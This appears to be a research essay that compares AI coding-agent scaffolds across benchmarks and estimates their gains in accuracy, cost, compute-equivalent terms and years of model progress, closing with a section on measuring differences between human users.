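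Each scaffold scored highest on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode. Chance could easily produce gaps this small. The reruns were useful because they showed how much the gaps can change between runs. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three scaffolds passed 24 tasks in the second.

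Four of the models also ran on pool447, which gives twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the interval ruled out an average difference of more than 2 points. The scores were this close even though Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

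Scaffolds with similar totals could still solve different tasks, so Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On hard45, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The scaffolds also didn't seem to specialize in particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 of those cases and a different one in the other 7.

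There were two clear exceptions, both with Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, where OpenCode scored 8 points below Claude Code and 9 below mini-SWE-agent. Part of the reason may be that OpenCode limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue if it reached the limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase could be due to chance.

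The other exception went the opposite way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard45, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On pool447, the same model's scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points. A programmer who relied on only one of the two exceptions would choose the wrong scaffold for the other model.

Liu and Han also tested whether a year of work on Claude Code had improved results with Claude Opus 5. The current release passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks, and a release from September 2025 passed 34. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line made no larger difference.

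Most of this evidence is about repairing code in existing repositories. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, however, the three scaffolds scored within 2 points of each other with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and on 150 data-analysis questions their ranking changed between runs.

### How large a gain has to be before a test can detect it

Only tasks that one scaffold passes and the other fails help to decide between them. Two runs on hard45 disagree on about 6 of the 45 tasks. If the scaffolds are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The same scaffold would win all six about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), which just passes the usual 5% threshold, but it would win at least five of the six 22% of the time. A scaffold could therefore lead by four tasks, or 9 percentage points, without good evidence that it is better.

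Liu and Han calculate that running each scaffold once on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 12.9 points only 50% of the time. With the larger set of 447 tasks, they would detect a difference of 5.2 points 80% of the time.

Several published gains are smaller than that. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, advertises that its own scaffold scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a search tool that added 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro. Noise could explain either gain if it comes from a single run, though that is less likely for the search tool, which helped several models by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro when it moved from a standard scaffold to Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is too large to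 dismiss as noise on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

A difference between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run but not when runs are combined. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on pool447, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

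### Other tests of competent scaffolds

In February 2026, METR asked whether its simple scaffolds were making models look worse than they are. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and vote on them.

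To judge the uncertainty, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything METR's scaffold was better. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex, and it acknowledges that its connections to both products were still rough. Programmers also use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 ended many runs by offering to do more work even though there was no user to reply.

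*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, even though tokens per solved task differed up to fortyfold. The 8-point gap is four tasks, and the study ran each combination only once, so the gap could be random variation between runs.

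Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired SWE-bench Pro and ran three models in three scaffolds on the 642 tasks that remained. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. Inkling was an exception similar to the one Liu and Han found, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two.

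Dan and colleagues also split the variance in whether an attempt passed or failed by source. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from one attempt to the next. These shares make scaffolds look even less important than they are, because the outcome of a single attempt is so noisy. At the average pass rate of 94%, the scaffold's 0.29% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between scaffolds, and the model's 2.65% to about 3.9 points between models. The high pass rate also limits what any scaffold could add. Kimi K3, for example, already solved 97.5% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent.

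Small engineering improvements to a scaffold may not add up over many releases. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, with a fixed Qwen model. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled, and some early releases did better than later ones.

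Fifty tasks are too few to compare one release with the next, but 3,500 attempts over 35 releases should have revealed a large upward trend. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have put the newer releases at a disadvantage because they made more tool calls. The test also covers only bug fixing, and a new release may add features that programmers value but that don't affect a bug-fixing score.

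### Large gains from changing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue from the published evidence that on long tasks, with models of comparable strength, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. Their most striking figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models on the same benchmarks in standard scaffolds. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), most benchmarks have a specialised scaffold, and a generalist scaffold uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark.

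On 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for such tasks, and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 also dropped 34 points, from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini dropped nearly 48. Even with only 50 tasks, these gaps are too large to be rerun noise, because 34 points is a net difference of 17 tasks.

The leaderboard's team found another large gap in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors then raised the Claude Code score to 95%, but only the rise from 42% to 78% came from the change of scaffold.

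Sonnet 4.5 gained less, going from 44% to 62%, and the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The results changed again when *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repaired the benchmark and reran the models on its 39 tasks.

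| Model | In CORE-Agent | In its developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the 36-point gap shrank to 8 points, or three tasks. This result is only loosely comparable with the original because Nadgir and colleagues had changed many of the tasks, and Opus 4.5 had reasoning switched on only in Claude Code. Opus 4.6 did better in the leaderboard's scaffold than in Anthropic's own, but GPT-5.4 still scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent.

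Two patterns in the logs may explain this. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent but 1% in Codex, where it usually got the number from the program's output. These models are weak at visual perception, so a scaffold that leads them to read charts will make them fail tasks they could otherwise solve. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon a paper's code and rewrite it, which worked 68% of the time, compared with 95% for repairing the original code.

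*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best evidence of a large effect for general assistant work. GAIA's questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds with more structure, with three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

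That 28-point gap excludes attempts ended by a software fault involving Anthropic's web tool. Counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest model gained as much as the weakest.

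### Why the results conflict

A low score sometimes reflects a poor adapter between the scaffold and the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM 5.1 on 350 software tasks in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strictly formatted text file that lists every altered line. The grading software could not apply the patch in 69% of cases, and the success rate was 19.3%. With a full adapter, the model edited the files and the test software extracted the changes. The success rate rose to 71.2%. (Liu and Han quote slightly different figures for the same comparison, 19.1% and 73.4%.) This 52-point gain is an artefact of testing. A programmer who uses OpenClaw on her own files never has to submit a patch to a grader, so she would not see the gain.

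Zheng and colleagues then gave seven scaffolds the full adapter and ran each one three times with three models.

| Model | Worst of seven scaffolds | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 60.9% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% |

GenericAgent came last with every model, by as much as 24.3 points. So some scaffolds are reliably bad, at least for coding. At the top, Hermes Agent beat OpenClaw by 1.9 points with all three models. This is some evidence against Liu and Han's conclusion that the better scaffold depends on the model, but the lead is small. Both studies are consistent with the good scaffolds performing about equally well and some others performing far worse.

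That would also explain most of the gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares a scaffold made for software tasks with a general-purpose one. Public leaderboards mix good and bad scaffolds in the same way. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at models submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard in at least two scaffolds, and found a median range of 15.6 points between each model's best and worst scaffolds. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model had a median range of 5.4 points. One company's scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Improving the scaffold around this fixed model added 23 points, but from a starting score of 40%.

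In the GAIA study, the plain loop had a web browser, while both structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace says that comparisons with the plain loop therefore measure the combined effect of the tools and the organisation of the work. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools may account for much of the gain. Starace also ran all the models with reasoning switched off, so a scaffold that makes a model write a plan first could be supplying something the model would ordinarily do for itself.

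How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. A command line already lets a coding agent search, edit and test, so a scaffold with a dozen more convenient tools lets it do little more. In web research, however, an agent without a good way to search may never reach the page it needs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It estimated agreement at 0.85 for the scientific tasks of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark, though the browsing estimate is very uncertain.

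Finally, some of the disagreement is about what to compare. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the model, and restrict their claim to models of comparable strength. Choosing similar models makes the effect of the model small. In Dan and colleagues' results, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 differ by about 0.9 points on average, and changing the scaffold moves their scores by 0.9 and 1.7 points. The scaffold matters at least as much as the model there, but both effects are small. To estimate how much a frozen model could still gain, the scaffold's effect in points is more useful than its size relative to the model's effect.

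### Replacing a bad scaffold and improving a good one

The size of the scaffold gap depends on which scaffolds people use now. Liu and Han's scores give a rough estimate for programmers who already use a well-maintained scaffold. If each model's users picked one of the three scaffolds at random and then switched to the one that scored best with that model, the average score would rise by about 4 points on hard45 and about 2 points on pool447. The true gain is probably smaller, because part of the top scaffold's lead is often luck.

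People who use a bad scaffold have much more to gain. They include a firm whose home-made agent loses track of long jobs, and an office worker who pastes code into a general assistant that cannot run it. Moving them to a good coding scaffold might add 10 to 40 points on tasks like these. As an invented example, suppose 90% of programmers use a scaffold 2 points below the best and 10% use one 30 points below. The average gap is then 4.8 points, and the 10% account for 3 of those points. A survey of which scaffolds people use would therefore improve the estimate more than another comparison of Claude Code and OpenCode.

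The exceptions also matter in practice. A developer whose model works poorly with its scaffold, as Qwen3.8-27B did with OpenCode, could gain 8 or 9 points by switching scaffolds, at almost no cost. To find out, she would have to test her model on her own tasks, preferably a few hundred of them and more than once.

### Scaffolds that nobody has built yet

These tests show that good existing scaffolds perform about equally well with current models, but they don't put an upper limit on what a future scaffold could do. Nearly all of these scaffolds run a model in a loop and give it a command line. Similar scores from three similar designs are little evidence of how well a very different design would perform, and chain of thought was that different when it was new.

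The benchmarks limit how much a new scaffold could improve the score. Claude Opus 5.5 passes about 95% of the pool447 tasks in Claude Code, so even a perfect scaffold could add only about 5 points there. On hard45 it passes 36 to 38 of 45, which leaves at most 9 tasks. But a skilled engineer would finish most of these tasks within a few hours. A scaffold that kept the same model working usefully on a project for two weeks would be very valuable but might not raise either score.

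Nadgir and colleagues' results give some evidence of what models could do with better direction. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. With an ideal system picking the best of three scaffolds for each task, Opus 4.5 would have solved all 39, which is 10 points above its score in Claude Code. However, choosing the best of three attempts would raise the score even if all three used the same scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues did not rerun Opus 4.5 in these scaffolds, so nobody can tell how much of the 10 points comes from the variety of scaffolds and how much from extra attempts. A real system would also have to recognise the right answer without seeing the grade.

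Automatic search might find better designs faster than engineers do. Zheng and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite GenericAgent, using its benchmark results as feedback. The rewritten scaffold gained 2.8 points with GLM 5.1, 3.4 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.6 with Qwen 3.6-flash. However, the final score came from the same tasks the program had used for feedback. The rewritten scaffold also still finished well behind Hermes Agent, so this is so far another example of improving a bad scaffold.

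Freezing a model also puts new scaffolds at a disadvantage. Developers increasingly train models to work in particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned for one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. If the weights never changed again, someone who designed a better scaffold could not retrain the model to suit it, so the scaffold would have to work with habits the model had learned in older ones.

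## Converting scaffold gains into cost and into years of model progress

A gain of one percentage point can be trivial or impressive, depending on the starting score. Improving from 50% to 51% eliminates one failure in fifty, while improving from 94% to 95% eliminates one in six. Researchers often correct for this with the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On that scale, the second improvement is nearly five times as large as the first (0.19 against 0.04). Even after this correction, equal gains on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard tasks.

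A gain in points also doesn't show how much computing the agent used. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that scores on many benchmarks depend heavily on how much computing an agent may use per task. A fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones. Vats and Golev cite results from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, while the number of input tokens differed 65-fold. The difference in tokens may matter more than the difference in scores to whoever pays for them.

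Researchers have converted scaffold gains into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, and into the money saved in reaching the same score.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the first unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C scores p, and the same model with some enhancement scores p\*. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that reaches p\* without the enhancement. Then

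compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

An enhancement has a gain of 5 if it helps as much as training with five times the compute. Both models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no training run using less compute could have reached the same score.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. One of their cases is LATS, a scaffold in which the model tries several next steps, tests its code, reflects on failures and continues from the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. They estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The gain from LATS was therefore equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computing. LATS also multiplied the computing for each answer by about 80.

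The estimate for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, required extrapolation. It assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. GPT-4 had about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 15 points higher, while LATS added 39 points over a simpler scaffold. LATS was therefore worth about a 400-fold increase in compute, or 10^(39/15). This figure comes from a line through two data points, and the estimate for the same scaffold on another benchmark was "more than 10."

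Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gave a typical range of 5 to 20 times in its headline and 5 to 30 times in its detailed results. Any retraining usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported the gain to policymakers as approximately five times, presenting what was mostly a lower bound as a typical value.

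Much of the survey doesn't apply to a frozen model, because many of its enhancements involved fine-tuning. These include tools such as a calculator or a web browser, cleaned datasets, and models that grade candidate answers. The enhancements that didn't change the weights all made each answer much more expensive.

| Enhancement without retraining | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
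|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |

Under a strict halt, which fixes the amount of computing per task, nobody could have used any of these at full strength, but under a middle halt they would all have been available to anyone willing to pay.

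Compute-equivalent gain is also a flawed unit because it rises when extra training compute helps less. The figure for chain of thought came from comparing PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (weights). Google had undertrained the larger one for its size, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. With later models the gain was much smaller, about 1.5 on several tasks. If more training doesn't help at all, any improvement has an infinite compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues got a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on competition maths, and conceded that some of their estimates seemed implausibly high.

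Their range is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a programmer who opens a coding agent in December 2026 already has most of the gains the survey measured and can't gain them again. The method is also hard to extend to modern scaffolds. A bare model can't edit a repository, so no amount of training compute would let it match a coding agent, and the ratio has no meaning. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents with other agents instead, and later researchers did so.

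### Whether enhancements add up

Estimating the total remaining gain requires knowing how much enhancements add when combined. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, but had too little data to check. Their best example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests whose developers added six improvements one after another. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly.

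In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the survey into a forecast. For their risk assessment work at SaferAI, they wanted to know how much more capable a leaked model would become as people built better tools around it, which is close to asking how much a frozen model could still gain.

They sorted enhancements published up to October 2023 into five categories, and guessed how much each one adds to its predecessors. For example, they gave solved examples a gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of 3, and guessed that the two overlap by half on a logarithmic scale. The pair is then worth 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45, rather than 78. To combine the categories, they ranked them from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and discounted each one more than the last:

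total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is a "composability constant" between 0 and 1. At 1 the categories multiply in full, and at 0 only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues set it at 0.6 and concluded that the total had been growing about tenfold a year.

Their category totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula gives a total gain of about 45,000 with M at 0.6, about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8. They considered all three values defensible, and almost no evidence favours one over another. In the one case they could check, ReAct and LATS on HotpotQA, the gains seemed to multiply in full, though they weren't sure they had read the figures correctly.

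Lifland and colleagues rightly asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Part of the growth came from using more computing on each answer, and they made no adjustment for diminishing returns on a single model. They doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which implies a limit to how much enhancements can improve a given model. By the end of the project, they thought compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws and recommended experiments that measure performance directly.

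### The cost of reaching the same score

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured scaffolds by cost instead. They took results for 18 models on coding, web browsing, science and customer service benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records each run's accuracy and cost. For each scaffold, they plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier through the best results. The horizontal distance between two frontiers shows how much less one scaffold costs than the other at the same accuracy.

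In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of the leaderboard's generalist scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. A scaffold's cost-accuracy frontier can include several models, so this may compare a cheap model in the specialist scaffold with an expensive one in the generalist scaffold. A firm that can choose any existing model can still save that much, but a programmer who keeps the same model shouldn't expect a saving close to that size.

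The effect also varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which covers data-driven scientific work, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy on average, but some did so only by using many more tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether scaffolds or models explain more of the differences in score between runs. They first predicted the logit of each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which accounted for about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

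Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, which helps explain why their result seems to contradict Dan and colleagues' finding that the model mattered far more than the scaffold. Strong models tend to be expensive, so controlling for cost attributes part of their advantage to price and shrinks the estimated effect of the model itself. The result therefore concerns value for money, and doesn't show that a better scaffold would help a programmer more than a better model would. The scaffolds also varied less in Dan and colleagues' study, which compared three competent coding scaffolds, while the leaderboard compares specialist scaffolds with a generalist one.

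Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on that baseline. Almost any scaffold would look good compared with one that has no tools, and most of the saving might disappear if the baseline were Claude Code. They also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which studied scaffolds that AI models had written for GPT-5.4-mini, found that the best ones owed much of their advantage to turning regularities in the benchmark into fixed code. A scaffold like that would save nothing on the web shop's bugs, which don't share the benchmark's patterns.

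### A fortyfold difference in tokens

Vats and Golev report the largest difference among ordinary coding scaffolds in tokens used per solved task, counting the tokens used on failures. The three scaffolds they compared had similar pass rates.

| Scaffold | Tokens per solved task, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 841,201 | 843,286 |
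| OpenCode | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The scaffolds took similar numbers of turns, so the difference must come from tokens per turn. Goose's totals come to only about 550 to 750 tokens a turn, which is suspiciously low for an agent that has to send the model its instructions and the history of the job at every step. Vats and Golev say the ratio is reliable because Goose does report a total, but they also list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. Goose may not count everything the other two count.

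OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report their tokens in the same way, and OpenCode used 1.4 times as many as OpenHands-SDK with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other. A programmer choosing between two respectable scaffolds should probably expect a token saving closer to that than to fortyfold. The saving in money could be even smaller, because the totals include text that the model has recently processed, which providers often discount.

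### From a saving to years

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, so a cost saving can be expressed as the time prices would take to fall by the same amount. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question. Across all the benchmarks, the price fell about 13-fold a year.

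If a scaffold cuts costs by a factor of S, and new models cut them by a factor of R each year, the scaffold is worth

years of progress = ln(S) / ln(R)

At a rate of 13-fold a year, a 100-fold saving is worth ln(100) / ln(13) ≈ 1.8 years of model progress, and a 3-fold saving is worth about five months. Gundlach and colleagues used a rate of 10-fold a year and got two years for their strongest cases. The 1.8-fold saving between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode is worth about three months at the 13-fold rate.

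The result depends heavily on R, and estimates of R disagree. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach's earlier paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), put the rate at 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that list prices fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, after adjusting for capability, speed and other features. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, made a similar adjustment and found that prices fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall from January 2026 onwards.

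| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in price | Years for a 3-fold saving | Years for a 100-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, score just reached | 75-fold | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 2.2 | 9 |
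| Zhu, existing models only | 1.07-fold | 16 | 66 |

Roodman and Bye track the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest model that can do it, counting every token it needs, while Zhu tracks the list price per token across the whole market. Zhu's 95% interval for the annual fall in that price is 10% to 59%. He couldn't establish that the price per completed task had also fallen, but he had little data on it. Roodman and Bye's measure is the closer match for a scaffold that saves tokens on whole tasks, but their benchmarks consist of maths problems, exam questions and games rather than long coding jobs.

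The last row is the relevant one for a halt. Zhu found that the whole decline came from new and more capable models, while the list prices of models already on sale fell by 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that prices for existing versions fell by 14% a year, but rose by about 11% when versions were weighted by use. Prices might fall faster in a halt, because developers could no longer compete by releasing new models and might cut the prices of old ones. Still, a programmer could wait many years for price cuts to save as much as a better scaffold does now.

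"Years of progress" refers only to cost here. A model released two years from now would do today's tasks more cheaply and could also do things that no current model can. A scaffold that cuts costs provides only the first benefit.

### Where lower cost leads to more output

Spending less on tokens doesn't directly raise labour productivity. Suppose, with invented prices, that the agent uses $2 of tokens to fix a bug at the web shop, and a programmer who costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the fix, for a total of $22. A scaffold that cut the token cost a hundredfold would lower the total to $20.02, but the programmer could still check only three fixes an hour.

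Even the fortyfold difference is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. At $1 per million tokens, solving a task with Qwen 3.6 Plus costs about $1.15 in OpenCode and 3 cents in Goose, a difference that would pay for a little over a minute of her work. She might reasonably care more about how each scaffold fails. In Vats and Golev's test, OpenHands-SDK finished with a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts, while Goose never did. If a cheap scaffold produces one more wrong fix, the time she spends finding it cancels the saving. OpenCode also spent about two turns per task doing nothing useful, which a programmer at her desk has to wait through.

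Cost does limit output when a job is too big for the budget and nobody has to check every result. If the shop wanted an agent to test all 10,000 of its product pages every week and report the broken ones, this would cost $20,000 a week at $2 a page, and the shop wouldn't do it. At 2 cents a page, it would cost $200 a week, and the shop would get a check it previously did without. Staff would only have to look at the pages the agent reported.

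Under a strict halt, a scaffold that needs a third of the tokens also lets the shop attempt each bug three times on the same token budget. The shop can then fix more bugs wherever it has good tests to choose between the attempts.

### Better scaffolds or a better model

There is a strong argument that work on scaffolds has been a poor use of effort, because people who worked hard on them have often gained less than they would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. The comparisons of coding scaffolds fit this view. A year of work on Claude Code added one or two solved tasks out of 45 for Claude Opus 5, while moving from one release of Claude Fable to the next doubled its score on families of visual questions.

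The price trend supports the same conclusion. When prices fall 13-fold a year, a team that spends five months building a scaffold to cut its costs 3-fold could have had about the same saving for free by waiting. The scaffold leaves the team better off only if it also makes the next model cheaper to run.

That may not happen, because a better model can do the scaffold's work itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this by training student models to do without a scaffold what a teacher model did with one. Students of the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did, but larger students narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it, especially when the scaffold was simple or the student could reason for longer. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that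 a model with only a short chain of thought cannot. So a scaffold can give a model of fixed size abilities that extra training may not, but a larger model might no longer need the scaffold.

If models stopped improving, waiting for a better one would no longer be an alternative to building a scaffold. With the prices of existing models falling by 7% a year, even a scaffold that cut costs by a fifth would be worth about three years of waiting. It would also stay useful for longer, because no new model would make it redundant. A firm that spends $30,000 on a scaffold that saves it $2,500 a month loses half its money if a new model replaces the scaffold after six months. Without new models, the firm breaks even after a year and goes on saving.

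A halt wouldn't make the scaffolds themselves better, however. If a year of skilled work adds one or two tasks out of 45, it adds the same number whether or not a new model is coming. A halt might even make good scaffolds harder to get. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini improved when it wrote its own scaffold, but much more when stronger models wrote one for it. Weaker models could still get that help during a halt, but the strongest model would have to rely on itself and human engineers.

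## Measuring how much users leave unused

Two programmers can use the same model in the same scaffold and get very different results. To measure this user gap, a researcher has to hold the model, the product and the work fixed and vary only the person. Holding the work fixed is the hard part. Suppose one programmer at the web shop closes 16 bugs a week with the agent and her colleague closes 12. She may direct the agent better, but she may also get easier bugs, or she may have been the faster programmer before the shop had an agent.

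Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, show how to separate these explanations. They analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered questions alone and then with one of two models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The statistical method gives each question a difficulty and each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In its simplest form, the logit of the chance of a correct answer is

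ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

so nobody looks skilled merely for having drawn easy questions.

People answered 55.5% of questions correctly when working alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama by 16. Treating each person's ability with AI as separate from their ability alone predicted their answers clearly better than assuming a single ability, and at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability without it. People who were good at working out what the AI knew did better with it, but were no better at solving problems by themselves.

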